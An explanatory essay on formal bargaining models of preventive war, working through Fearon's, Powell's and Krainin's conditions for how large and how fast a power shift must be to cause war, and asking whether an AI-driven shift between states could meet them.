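# How the Speed and Size of Power Shifts Lead to Preventive War, and What This Implies for AI Takeoff

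## Why a state might fight now to avoid being weaker later

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to lose power relative to a rival and would rather fight before that happens. The political scientist Jack Levy notes in *Preventive War* (2011) that historians have found this reasoning behind wars over nearly three thousand years. In the 1990s, political scientists began to model it with simple mathematics and found that the risk of war depends heavily on how large the coming shift in power is and how quickly it arrives. The same concern now arises with artificial intelligence (AI), because a country that pulled far ahead might gain a military lead that its rivals could never undo.

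The mathematics comes from the bargaining model of war, in which states either agree on how to divide something of value or fight a costly war. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gave the model its best-known form and used it to explain preventive war. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that several apparently different causes of war all work through large, rapid shifts in power.

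### The puzzle of costly war

War kills people and destroys property, so whatever settlement a war produces, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand. Powell calls the question of why they fight anyway the inefficiency puzzle. Fearon argues that showing leaders expected to gain more than they would lose is not enough to explain a war. Even if both governments expect to gain from fighting, some division of the spoils should leave them both better off than war would, so an explanation has to show why they failed to agree on one.

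Suppose two states, R and S, dispute a territory worth 1. R's power will later rise and S's will decline. If they fight, the winner takes the whole territory, but the fighting destroys a share d of its value. Let p be the chance that R wins. R's expected payoff from war is then p(1 − d), and S's is (1 − p)(1 − d). With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, each state's war payoff is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Neither state will accept a peaceful deal that gives it less than its war payoff.

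The two war payoffs add up to 0.8, while the territory is worth 1, so any peaceful split that gives R between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both sides than war. That interval is the bargaining range. Its width, 0.2, is the bargaining surplus, the value the two sides save by not fighting.

Unequal power alone gives neither state a reason to fight, because the range does not close when one side is much stronger. If p is 0.95, R's war payoff is 0.76 and S's is 0.04, so the range runs from 0.76 to 0.96, exactly as wide as before. The weak state gets a bad deal, but it still prefers that deal to a war it would probably lose. Powell concludes that if both sides know all the facts, a state facing a stronger and dissatisfied rival always does better to concede, however much it has to concede, because it only needs to match what the rival could win by fighting and it keeps whatever the war would have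 destroyed.

In Fearon's own illustration, two sides can divide $100 or fight for it. Each has an even chance of winning the whole sum, but each pays $20 to fight, win or lose. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and both do better with any split that gives each side between $31 and $69. Powell's version, which gives the 0.4 above, treats the losses from war slightly differently. The destruction comes out of the prize itself, and the loser ends with nothing.

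Fearon grants that an indivisible prize, such as a throne, could in principle prevent a peaceful bargain. He doubts that this matters much in practice, since states can pay each other or link one dispute to another. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Powell argues that even if a territory must go whole to one side, the two states could draw lots for it with the same odds that a war would give them. With even odds, each would expect 0.5 from the draw, compared with 0.4 from a war. However, the loser may refuse to hand the territory over, and nobody can enforce the deal.

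### Dividing a benefit year after year

States that quarrel over a territory, a trade route or a sphere of influence draw benefits from it every year. The models add up these benefits by discounting, which means counting a benefit for less the later it comes. At a discount rate r of 5% a year, $100 that arrives next year is worth about $95 today, $100 in ten years about $61, and $100 in thirty years about $23. The discount factor δ expresses the rate as a multiplier, so at 5% a year δ is 1/1.05, or roughly 0.952. A patient state has δ near 1 and gives the distant future almost the same weight as the present.

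A benefit worth 1 every year forever, starting now, adds up to 1/(1 − δ), or 21 at a 5% discount rate. Powell assumes that the winner of a war gets the whole stream, but that the war permanently destroys a fraction d of it. With even odds and d = 0.2, each state's war payoff is 0.4 × 21 = 8.4. If the odds never change, repetition doesn't change the argument, because in every year both states prefer any steady split that gives each of them between 0.4 and 0.6 of the benefit to war.

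It is hard to say how heavily real leaders discount the future. Levy points out that elected leaders may have short horizons, because they are held responsible for a war fought now but can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors. He also cites evidence that people discount future losses less than future gains, which would lead leaders to give a coming decline more weight.

### The promise a rising state cannot keep

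Now let the odds change. This year p is 0.5. From next year on it will be 0.95, and both states know it.

R has good reason to avoid a war this year, while its odds of winning are only even. Suppose it offers S 0.45 of the benefit every year from now on and keeps 0.55 for itself. Over all the years, the offer is worth 9.45 to S and 11.55 to R, while a war now is worth 8.4 to each. Both would accept the deal if they could be sure it would last.

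Next year, however, R could fight and expect 0.76 of the benefit in every later year, so it will have no reason to keep accepting 0.55. From then on, S can keep at most 0.24, and only if it captures the entire surplus from avoiding war. It does so in Powell's version, where S makes the offers. In Fearon's version, R makes the demands and pushes S down to its own war payoff, which is 0.04 in this example. S can foresee this today, so it cannot rely on R's promise to leave it 0.45, even if R's leaders mean it.

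R can still try to keep the peace by making concessions now. In Fearon's model, the most it can give S this year is the whole of this year's benefit. If the coming drop in S's power is big enough, this is less than S will lose later, and S does better to attack while its odds are still even. Fearon and Powell both derive exactly how big the drop must be. War leaves R worse off too, and R would have bound itself to a deal if it could. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some deal to war, but one of them would later have reason to break it and has no way to commit to keeping it, because no court or police force can enforce a deal between states.

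Fearon stresses that the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger, even if it expects no attack. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. The worry was that Iraq, having taken Kuwait and perhaps Saudi Arabia next, would gain bargaining power from controlling so much oil. Nobody thought it would invade the United States.

The argument doesn't require anyone to be mistaken or malicious. R and S agree completely about their relative strength, both this year and next, whereas the historian Geoffrey Blainey held that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about it. Their agreement helps cause the attack, because S would not attack if it failed to see its decline coming. S has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than give way, R would gain no leverage from its new strength. But with a 5% chance of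 winning, S would not want to carry out the threat, and R knows that.

Fearon's historical case is Germany and Russia before 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia might never have attacked, but it could have pressed harder in the Balkans, where Germany's ally Austria-Hungary was vulnerable. In principle, Russia could have promised restraint there in return for peace. Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing, because a stronger Russia would have drifted into a more aggressive policy that Austria would have had to accept. He does not claim that this reasoning caused the war by itself. At the start of the July crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would let Austria have its way, but their fear of decline made them more willing to risk war.

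That modest reading fits the evidence better than bolder claims such as A. J. P. Taylor's, quoted by Fearon, that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Levy, who has studied the subject for decades, can think of no case in which the preventive motive was enough on its own to cause a war, so he prefers to treat prevention as a strategy that states adopt rather than a kind of war.

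### Preventive and preemptive war

A state fights a preventive war because it expects its position to be worse in a few years, even though no attack on it is imminent. In a preemptive war, a state believes that an attack on it is imminent and strikes first to gain the advantage of moving first. People often use the two terms interchangeably, and governments have reasons to blur the distinction, since most lawyers regard preventive war without United Nations approval as illegal. The Bush administration presented the 2003 invasion of Iraq as preemptive, although a main argument for it was that Iraq might later acquire a nuclear capability.

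Preemption has its own version of the commitment problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. With the numbers above, suppose that whichever side strikes first has a 65% chance of winning. Each state can then expect 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 from a surprise attack. Together these add up to 1.04, which is more than the whole territory, so no division leaves both sides content to wait. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large. Even in July 1914, when European leaders believed strongly in the value of striking first, they did not reason this way, and they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. A first-strike advantage is more likely to narrow the bargaining range, which makes other causes of war more dangerous.

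Powell finds that the same mechanism, a shift of power, underlies both preemptive and preventive war. When striking first brings an advantage, a state that waits gives its rival the chance to strike instead, and this amounts to a sudden shift of power against the state that waited. That shift leads to preemptive war. In a preventive war, the shift comes from economic growth, rearmament or new technology, and would happen whatever the two states did that day.

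### What the models assume, and why

Both models make assumptions that no real crisis fully meets. They treat a state as a single actor with one set of aims, which chooses whatever brings the highest expected benefit. They also assume complete information, meaning that each side knows the odds, the costs, the other side's aims and how all of these will change.

Fearon traces war between rational states to two main sources, the commitment problem and private information. A government knows things about its forces and its resolve that its rival does not, and has reason to bluff about them. In a real crisis, the two sources are hard to separate. Assuming complete information removes the second, so if war still breaks out in the model, misjudgement cannot be the cause, and the effect of shifting power can be studied on its own.

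Powell adds a historical reason. Most models built on private information imply that war would not occur if both sides learned the truth, which he thinks gives a strange account of the 1930s. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for years, and this uncertainty delayed war because Britain kept offering concessions. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, Britain became more certain about whom it was dealing with and readier to fight.

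The assumption that each state acts as a single actor is harder to defend, and one of Powell's own models shows how it can fail. In that model, a governing faction is more likely to keep power if it fights and wins than if it settles, so it may choose war even though the country as a whole would gain from peace. Domestic politics can also discourage war, since a leader who would lose office after a failed war has good reason to put off a preventive one. The models therefore describe the pressure that a shift in power puts on two governments, but they do not predict whether a particular government will respond by going to war.

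### Whether AI could shift power in this way

Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), which predates the formulas, argues that the strength of a state's preventive motive depends on how fast it expects to decline and how much weaker it expects to become. His later article adds that some shifts come in sudden steps, from an arms sale, a finished railway or a technological breakthrough, and that the usual statistics on armies, economies and populations miss them. His clearest example is a state about to acquire nuclear weapons.

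Several recent works ask whether AI might cause such a power shift. Fearon contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, a collection of papers on the race to build AI that could match people across most kinds of work. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) addresses the commitment problem directly, asking how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries if AI gave it the power to do so. It concludes that adversaries would be hard to convince if they were very confident that the United States would gain this power and want to use it, and easier to convince if they remained unsure.

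*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that states would go to war over AI. AI far beyond human ability is still a theoretical possibility, policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to picture a government attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But the paper also notes that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and judges that a state might do so again if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves at an accelerating pace. These doubts concern what governments would notice and dare to do. The models address an earlier question, which is whether AI could raise one state's chance of winning a war so far and so quickly that nothing it offered beforehand would make up for what its rival stood to lose.

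## How large a shift must be to cause war

Powell finds how large a shift must be to cause war by comparing the most that R can credibly offer S with what S could expect from fighting immediately.

### The best offer R can make

Each period, R and S divide a benefit worth 1. A period is the time between rounds of bargaining, which is a year in the examples here. The whole stream of benefits is worth B = 1/(1 − δ), or 21 at a discount rate of 5%. R's chance of winning a war is p this year and p' from next year on. R's war payoff is therefore p(1 − d)B this year and p'(1 − d)B next year, while S's this year is (1 − p)(1 − d)B.

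This year, R can hand S the entire benefit, which is worth 1. From next year on, S can count only on what remains of the stream after R has taken its war payoff, p'(1 − d)B, and S multiplies that remainder by δ because it starts a year later. S therefore attacks if

(1 − p)(1 − d)B > 1 + δ[B − p'(1 − d)B].

If p rises from 0.5 to 0.95 and d = 0.2, S's payoff from war now is 8.4. Next year R's war payoff will be 0.76 × 21 = 15.96, which leaves 5.04 for S, worth 4.8 today. With this year's benefit of 1, the best credible offer is worth 5.8 to S, so S gains 2.6 by attacking.

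R loses much more from the war than S gains. R would have kept 15.2 under that offer and gets 8.4 from fighting, but it cannot credibly add the missing 2.6.

### Comparing the shift with the surplus

Powell rearranges the inequality so that it compares two quantities. A stream that starts today is worth today's benefit plus the discounted value of the same stream starting next year, so 1 + δB = B. Write M for a war payoff, with M' for R's war payoff next year. S then attacks if M(S) + δM'(R) > B, which means that what S can secure now and what R can secure next year add up to more than there is to divide. Subtracting both states' present war payoffs from each side gives

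δM'(R) − M(R) > B − [M(R) + M(S)].

The left side is the rise in R's war payoff from one period to the next, and the right side is the bargaining surplus. This is Powell's one-period condition, under which peace fails when the shift in power within one period is larger than the surplus. In the example, R's war payoff rises by 15.2 − 8.4 = 6.8 and the surplus is 21 − 16.8 = 4.2, so the difference is again 2.6.

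Dividing everything by B turns the condition into a statement about chances of winning:

(1 − d)(δp' − p) > d.

If both states are very patient, δ is close to 1 and the condition becomes approximately Δ(1 − d) > d, or Δ > d/(1 − d), where Δ = p' − p is the size of the shift. If war would destroy a fifth of the value (d = 0.2), R's chance of winning must jump by more than 25 percentage points in one period to cause war. The threshold is about 11 points if war would destroy a tenth of the value and about 43 points if it would destroy three tenths.

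Impatience raises the threshold because R can offer S the whole first year's benefit as compensation, and that payment matters more to a government that cares less about later years. With δ = 0.95 and even odds at the start, the shift must exceed about 0.29 to cause war. If R's chance of winning rose only from 0.5 to 0.7, its best credible offer would be worth 9.8 to S, well above the 8.4 that S could get by fighting, so the two could keep the peace.

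R doesn't have to overtake S for the condition to hold. If R's chance of winning rises from 5% to 35% within a year, S would probably still win a war fought after the shift. But S would have to give R about a third of the disputed good, almost all of which S now holds, and by the formula it does better to attack first.

The same threshold applies to preemptive war. If striking first raises a state's chance of winning by f and being struck first lowers it by f, a state that waits risks a shift of 2f. For patient states, no peaceful division holds if 2f(1 − d) > d. In the earlier example of a surprise attack, 2f is 0.3, above the threshold of 0.25.

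### The ceiling on war costs

R's chance of winning cannot rise above 1, so some wars are too destructive for any shift to meet the condition. Setting p' = 1 and δ close to 1 gives (1 − d)(1 − p) > d, and solving for d gives

d < (1 − p)/(2 − p).

If R starts with even odds of winning and war would destroy more than a third of the value, no shift meets the condition for war, even one that immediately makes R certain to win. This ceiling is calculated from Powell's formula, but he does not report it. It is 43% if R starts with a one-in-four chance of winning and 20% if R starts with a three-in-four chance, and it never exceeds one half. Discounting lowers it a little. With a 5% discount rate and R's chance rising from 0.5 to 0.95, the ceiling is about 29%.

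At the ceiling, what S can expect from a war now and what R can expect from a war next year add up to exactly the whole prize. Suppose war would destroy one third of the prize. If S fights now at even odds, it can expect half of the remaining two thirds, which is one third of the original value. If R is sure to win next year, it can expect two thirds. R can therefore leave S one third in peace and do no worse than by fighting, and S can expect no more than that from a war now.

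However, this only shows that R *could* leave S a third. S must also be able to hold R to those terms once R is much stronger, even though S would lose any war it started over them. S can do so in Powell's model, where S makes the offers, but not in Fearon's, where R makes the demands.

### Fearon's version and fixed costs

In Fearon's 1995 model, war imposes a fixed, one-time cost on each side and leaves the prize undamaged. If S's cost is c, its payoff from war this year is (1 − p)B − c.

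After the shift, R's demands leave S with exactly its war payoff, (1 − p')B − c. If S keeps the peace this year, the most it can get is this year's whole benefit plus the discounted value of that later payoff, so it attacks if

(1 − p)B − c > 1 + δ[(1 − p')B − c].

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) and cancelling terms gives Fearon's condition:

δp' − p > c(1 − δ)².

Suppose c is 2.1, which is what war costs S at even odds in Powell's version. At a 5% discount rate, the right-hand side is about 0.005, and S attacks if R's chance of winning will rise from 0.5 to anything above 0.53. Under Powell's condition, it would have to rise to about 0.79.

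The cost of war hardly matters in this model because S bears it whether or not it fights. If S fights now, it loses 2.1. If it waits, it loses the same 2.1 to R's later demands, which leave S with only what it would have after a war. Waiting delays the loss by a year, which at a 5% discount rate saves S 0.1, and also gives S this year's whole benefit of 1. S will therefore attack if the shift would take more than 1.1 from it.

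Fearon's threshold is lower than Powell's because R sets the terms and the cost of war is fixed. To separate these two effects, the table gives the smallest one-year rise in R's chance of winning, starting from even odds, at which S prefers to attack. The figures are calculated from the two models, assuming that war destroys a fifth of the benefit in every later year where damage lasts, and that each side bears a one-time cost of 2.1 where costs are fixed.

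| Discount rate | R sets terms, fixed costs (Fearon) | R sets terms, lasting damage | S sets terms, fixed costs | S sets terms, lasting damage (Powell) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

A fixed cost of war matters less as states become more patient, because they value the stream of future benefits more while the cost stays the same. At a 5% discount rate the stream is worth 21, and a cost of 2.1 is a tenth of it. At 1% the stream is worth 101, and the same cost is about a fiftieth. For an extremely patient state, avoiding war saves so little relative to the stakes that even a small shift in power outweighs the savings. Powell makes this point about a related model of Fearon's in which the shift comes from a concession, such as giving up a mountain pass. He thinks it is more natural to assume that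 war destroys a share of the benefits, which keeps war costly however patient the states are.

Real wars cause both one-time and lasting losses. If a country rebuilds its cities within twenty years, their destruction is closer to a one-time loss, but land that nobody can live on again and people who will never have children are losses in every later year. The more of the damage that can be repaired, the more a patient government should worry about small shifts in power.

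The table also shows that the threshold depends heavily on who sets the terms. When R does, it falls almost to zero for patient states, even if the damage lasts. Powell explains in his appendix that a state with more bargaining power takes more of the surplus, which cushions it against an adverse shift. If the two states split the surplus evenly after the shift, very patient states would fight over a shift of more than 0.125, half of Powell's threshold. This figure is again calculated from the model.

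### Power as what a war would bring

The idea behind the condition applies beyond war between states. In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) proved that it holds in a broad class of two-player games where the situation can change between periods, partly at random and partly through the players' actions.

The proof starts by supposing that the two sides have an arrangement under which they never fight. At every point R must expect at least its war payoff, or it would fight, so S gets at most the rest of the total. If at some point the rest is less than S's own war payoff, S will fight and the arrangement breaks down. This argument does not depend on who makes the offers, how many rounds of talks there are or what either side threatens. If neither side can bind itself and every possible peaceful arrangement contains such a point, no bargaining procedure can prevent a fight.

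The situation may change at random, and S must decide before it learns what will happen, so the condition uses the expected value of R's war payoff next period. A 50% chance that R's odds will improve by 0.6 counts the same as a certain improvement of 0.3.

If nothing changes from one period to the next, the condition never holds. Next period's war payoff equals this period's, so after discounting the left-hand side is negative and cannot exceed the surplus on the right, which is at least zero.

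Powell measures power by each side's minmax payoff, the amount it can secure whatever the other side does. In the war models, this is the war payoff. Weapons, troops and economic output affect power only by changing this payoff. If R doubled its arsenal but the extra weapons would not raise its war payoff, power would not shift. R's power can also rise while its chance of winning stays the same, if a new technology would let it win with less destruction.

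Suppose that R's chance of winning rises from 0.5 this year to 0.75 next year, and that the discount rate is 5%. If war in either year would destroy 20% of the benefit (d = 0.2), S keeps the peace. But if war next year would destroy only 5%, R could expect to get 71% of the benefit by fighting then, so S does better to attack now.

A state might also accept a terrible war now if its rival were about to become able to win one that destroyed very little. If R's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.95 and a war next year would destroy only 5%, Powell's general condition for war holds as long as a war this year would destroy less than about 72%. The limit is 29% if later wars would be as destructive as one this year. These figures are calculated from Powell's condition.

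Powell shows that the condition also fits several existing models of domestic politics. In Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model of coups, a rich elite out of power can overthrow an elected government without losing much only during an economic crisis. The government would like to buy the elite off with low taxes, but once the economy recovers, the threat of a coup will disappear, and with it the government's reason to keep taxes low, so the elite stages its coup during the crisis. In Fearon's model of separatist wars, rebels keep fighting while the government is temporarily weak because they expect it to break its promises of autonomy once it is strong again. In Rui de Figueiredo's model, a party that rarely wins elections uses its time in office to protect its policies with procedures that its opponents cannot easily undo, even though this makes the policies work less well.

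In each of these models, the same commitment problem leads one side to use its power while it still has it. However, a condition can fit a model without explaining real events. Powell judges that the direct evidence is strongest for legislatures, where an election can turn a minority into a majority overnight. For example, De Figueiredo found that American fiscal conservatives were more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out single items of spending, when they were politically weak. It is harder to see how military power could change as quickly. In his 1999 work on war, Powell suggested that different rates of economic growth produce shifts too small to meet the condition, though he added that plausible numbers for such simple models are extremely hard to find.

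### What the condition leaves out

Powell's condition is sufficient for war, at least in the model, but not necessary. When it fails, some credible offer would satisfy S, but S may not get that offer. R may set the terms, as in Fearon's model, or may be unable to hand over the whole of this year's benefit. In Powell's 1999 model, S gets only its existing share of the territory in the last year before R can threaten war. If that share is one half, the threshold falls from 0.29 to 0.26, assuming lasting damage, a 5% discount rate and even odds. The difference disappears for very patient states, because one year matters little to them.

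War can also break out without any shift in power, and not only because of misjudgement or domestic politics. Powell describes how the cost of keeping armies can cause it. Suppose two very patient states have to arm in every period to deter each other. A state that attacked and won could stop spending on arms and use the money for other things. At least one of them therefore prefers to attack if war would destroy a smaller share of their resources than the two together spend on arms. If they spent a quarter of their combined resources on arms and war would destroy a fifth, at least one would want to fight even though the balance of power between them was not changing.

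Powell finds this reasoning in a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, written before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower seems to have believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he feared that paying for deterrence indefinitely would "drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the government would have to consider whether it had a duty to start a war at the best moment it could choose.

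The one-period condition also compares only one period with the next, so it can miss a decline spread over several periods. If R's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.95 in equal steps over five years, it rises by 0.09 a year, far below the threshold of 0.25. The condition is never met, yet S ends up as weak as if the whole shift had happened at once.

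## How fast a shift must be

In Powell's condition, a shift counts as rapid if it is large within a single round of bargaining. But the model does not specify how long a round lasts, and the result can depend on that length.

The same shift in military power can lead to war or peace depending on how often R and S bargain. Suppose that R's chance of winning climbs steadily from 0.5 to 0.95 over four years, with d = 0.2 and a 5% discount rate. If they bargain once every four years, the whole rise falls within one round, so the condition holds and S attacks. If they bargain every two years, the condition fails in both rounds and they can keep the peace.

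This happens because the bargaining surplus, the fifth of all future benefits that war would destroy, does not depend on how often the two sides meet, while the rise in R's chance of winning between meetings gets smaller as meetings become more frequent. With monthly meetings, the rise is less than one percentage point, compared with a threshold of at least 25. Since governments can talk on any day, the one-period condition, taken literally, predicts war only over a sudden jump in power. Even a very quick shift would pass peacefully if it were smooth.

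A 1996 model of Fearon's, which Powell examines, seems to support this. In that model R grows stronger by gaining territory, so each concession from S helps R demand the next one. Fearon proved that the two never fight as long as small concessions change the odds of winning only slightly. R asks for a little at a time, and each demand leaves S indifferent between accepting and fighting. War breaks out only if the odds jump, for example because a ridge or a river gives its owner a military advantage. Powell finds that if war destroys a share d of all later benefits, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) for war to break out, which is 25 percentage points when d is 0.2.

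However, R's power in that model grows only through S's concessions, so R can avoid war by not asking for too much at once. Economic growth and new technology shift power at a pace that doesn't depend on those concessions. Even if such a shift is perfectly smooth, S can lose more over a few years than R can compensate it for in that time.

### Adding up a shift over several years

In *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, Krainin (2015) allowed the shift to last any number of rounds and found that war follows in more cases than Powell's condition covers. The argument works backward from the end of the shift.

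If R and S bargain every year during the same four-year rise, R's chance of winning goes up by about 11 points between rounds. By year 4, R's war payoff of 15.96 leaves at most 5.04 for S. The most S can get in year 3 is that year's entire benefit plus the discounted 5.04, which comes to 5.8, as in the one-year shift. The same calculation gives 6.5 for year 2, 7.2 for year 1 and 7.9 for today. S expects 8.4 from a war today, so it attacks, even though R could offer it the entire benefit for four years.

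| Year | R's chance of winning | S's payoff from war that year | Most S can get in peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.50 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 5.0 |

S has a reason to fight for less than a year. A year from now, the best peace S could get would be worth more to it than war. The gap widens after that because S's war payoff falls by about 1.9 a year, while its best peace payoff falls by only about 0.7. A state in this position must either fight immediately or concede permanently.

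Powell's condition fails in all of these years because it compares each year only with the next. Next year R could expect 10.3 from a war. If R accepted that amount, 10.7 would be left for S, and with this year's benefit the best offer would be worth 11.2 to S today, more than the 8.4 it could get by fighting. But R can do better by waiting three more years and then fighting for 15.96. That is worth 13.8 when discounted to next year, which leaves only 7.2 for S.

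The calculation can be written in one line. Suppose that S receives the whole benefit for T years and after that whatever R's war payoff leaves over. In total, S gets B − δ^T M_T(R), where M_T(R) is R's war payoff at the end of those T years. With M(S) for S's war payoff today, S attacks if

M(S) + δ^T M_T(R) > B.

In this multi-period condition, T is the future date that maximizes δ^T M_T(R), because R's discounted war payoff might peak before the shift is complete. If that date is next year, this is Powell's one-period condition. As in Powell's 2004 proof, the result holds whoever makes the offers.

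In terms of chances of winning, with p₀ for R's chance now and p₁ for its chance after T years, the condition becomes

δ^T p₁ − p₀ > d/(1 − d).

The threshold on the right is the same one that very patient states face in Powell's model, 0.25 in the example. But here it applies to the whole shift, after discounting R's later chance of winning for the years the shift takes. The length of a bargaining round doesn't matter, because the discount depends on how many years pass, not the number of rounds.

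The threshold depends on how a model represents the losses from war. In the multiplicative version used so far, war destroys a share d of whatever the winner gets. Powell's 1999 model, as he summarises it, has an additive version, in which each state loses a fixed amount of every year's benefit, win or lose. If that amount is 0.1 for each state, today's war payoffs are still 0.4 of the benefit each. After the shift, R would lose 0.1 of the benefit by fighting, not 0.19, so it can insist on 0.85 instead of 0.76. For very patient states, the shift has to exceed 0.2, the sum of the two losses, rather than 0.25. The additive figures are calculated from the multi-period condition.

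Powell treated gradual change mainly in his 1999 model. In each round, the declining state S either attacks or proposes a division of a territory, and the rising state R can accept, refuse or fight. If R accepts, the proposal becomes the status quo for the next round. Powell doubted that economic growth could cause war because he compared each round only with the next. But R's gains in power accumulate over many rounds, while R can compensate S in any year with no more than that year's benefit. Krainin therefore concludes that relatively slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war.

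He presents the result as a bridge to power transition theory, an older school founded by A. F. K. Organski, which predicts major wars when a rising challenger draws level with the leading state. Writers in that school describe shifts that take decades. Checking whether the formula covers shifts that slow requires putting numbers on "relatively slow".

### The longest shift that still causes war

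S prefers war today if the discounted value of R's later war payoff is more than the total benefit minus S's war payoff today. In the example, S's war payoff today is 0.4 of the total, so the most S will leave R in peace is a stream worth 0.6. After the shift, R will be able to insist on 0.76. S can accept peace if waiting for the shift to finish reduces the present value of that 0.76 to 0.6 or less, and otherwise it attacks.

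Discounting continuously at a rate r, this happens after

T* = (1/r) ln[p₁ / (p₀ + d/(1 − d))]

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. T* is the longest triggering shift. If the shift to p₁ will be complete in less than T* years, S would rather fight now than accept a lasting peace. The table gives T* for a rise from 0.5 to 0.95. The figures are arithmetic from the multi-period condition, and Krainin does not report them.

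| Share of value war destroys | r = 2% | r = 5% | r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.1 | 22 years | 8.8 years | 4.4 years |
| d = 0.2 | 11.8 years | 4.7 years | 2.4 years |
| d = 0.3 | 1.1 years | 0.5 years | 0.2 years |

Adding up the benefits year by year, as in the earlier examples, gives 4.8 years instead of the 4.7 in the middle of the table. That is why a four-year rise led to war above and a five-year rise would not.

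How fast a shift must be depends heavily on how destructive the war would be. If war would destroy 10% of the value at stake, a government with a 5% discount rate has reason to attack even if the shift takes almost nine years. At 30%, the shift has to happen within about six months, and above 31% no shift to 0.95 is fast enough. A small error in estimating a war's destructiveness can therefore matter more than an error of several years in estimating when the shift will come.

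A smaller shift has to happen faster to make S attack. With d = 0.2 and r = 5%, a rise in R's chance of winning to only 0.8 would have to happen within 1.3 years, and a rise to 0.75 would not be enough at any speed. If a war today would destroy a fifth of the value but a war after the shift only a twentieth, T* increases from 4.7 years to 8.2.

T* also depends on how strong R is at the start. It is 4.7 years for a rise from 0.5 to 0.95, but about 10 years for a rise of the same size from 0.05 to 0.5. When R starts at 0.05, S can expect 0.76 of the benefit by fighting, so getting the whole benefit for a few years improves on its war payoff by only 0.24 a year. At even odds, the improvement is 0.6 a year. A dominant state therefore has more reason to fight over a gradual loss of its lead than an equal has to fight over falling behind by the same amount, at least if the war would be no more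 destructive.

All of these figures can understate how slow a shift can be and still cause war. One reason is that T* assumes R's discounted war payoff is highest at the end of the shift. Suppose that R's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the first two years, then slowly to 0.95 by year ten. Ten years is more than twice T*, but S attacks at once because the two-year rise to 0.9 is enough to cause war. This problem doesn't occur with a steady rise, since any steady rise fast enough to cause war in the example has its strongest effect at the end.

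The other reason is that T* gives S the best deal that R could credibly offer. If R sets the terms, S gets less, and much slower shifts can lead to war.

### Patient governments

T* is inversely proportional to the discount rate, so halving r doubles the maximum length of a shift that can cause war. With d = 0.2 and a discount rate of 1%, S would have reason to attack over a shift that took almost 24 years. As r approaches zero, the time limit disappears, and S attacks over any sufficiently large shift.

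This runs against a common intuition that far-sighted governments are more peaceful. In many models of repeated dealings, patience does help the two sides cooperate. In de Figueiredo's model, which Powell describes, two political parties can each overturn the other's policies when in office. If power changes hands often enough and both parties care enough about the future, each leaves the other's policies alone to avoid retaliation when it is next out of office.

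S has no such turn to look forward to, because its decline is permanent. R can only offer extra benefits in return during the years before the shift is complete, and the more patient S is, the less these few years count compared with all the years afterwards. At the rates in the example, S attacks if the future is discounted by less than about 21% over the time the shift takes. The discount reaches 21% after nearly five years at 5% a year, or nearly twelve years at 2%, so S attacks if the shift is faster than that.

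The same arithmetic suggests that insecure governments should be less inclined to preventive war. Suppose a leader discounts the future by 5% a year, has a 5% chance of losing office each year and cares nothing about what happens afterwards. The leader's effective discount rate is then about 10%, and T* falls from 4.7 years to 2.4. Levy's point about elected leaders with short horizons leads to the same result. But a leader who expects to lose power without a war has a different reason to fight, which this calculation leaves out.

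The discount rate is also the number in the formula that nobody can observe. Analysts can roughly estimate military odds and war damage, but few governments write down how much weight they give to their country's position in thirty years. Discount rates of 2% and 10% are both defensible, and T* differs by a factor of five between them. The formula is therefore better for showing how a result changes with its assumptions than for predicting whether a particular state will fight.

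### War after a delay

Krainin's other main finding is that a shift in power may cause war only after some time has passed. Suppose both states know that R's chance of winning will stay at 0.5 for ten years and then jump to 0.95. Today, the most S can get from a lasting peace is worth 11.2, more than the 8.4 it can expect from war, because the jump is far away and the ten years of benefits before it are valuable.

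Five years before the jump, peace is worth at most 8.5 to S, and war is worth 8.4. Four years before, war is still worth 8.4, but peace is worth at most 7.9. Starting about T* before the jump, S would therefore rather attack than live in peace indefinitely.

S need not attack at that moment, though. Its odds in a war don't worsen until the jump, and each year of peace postpones the destruction. If S makes the offers, it can get 0.6 of the benefit in each of those years, compared with 0.4 from a war. It therefore does best to wait and attack in the last round before the jump. T* is the earliest point at which the shift gives S a reason to prefer war to lasting peace, but the war may come later.

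Several quiet years do not show that S has accepted its coming decline. Early warning alone does not remove the danger either. R and S have a decade to negotiate, but at the end of it R is still about to become much stronger and still cannot make binding promises. The delay helps only if they use it to change something that affects whether S attacks, such as the size of the jump or R's ability to make such promises.

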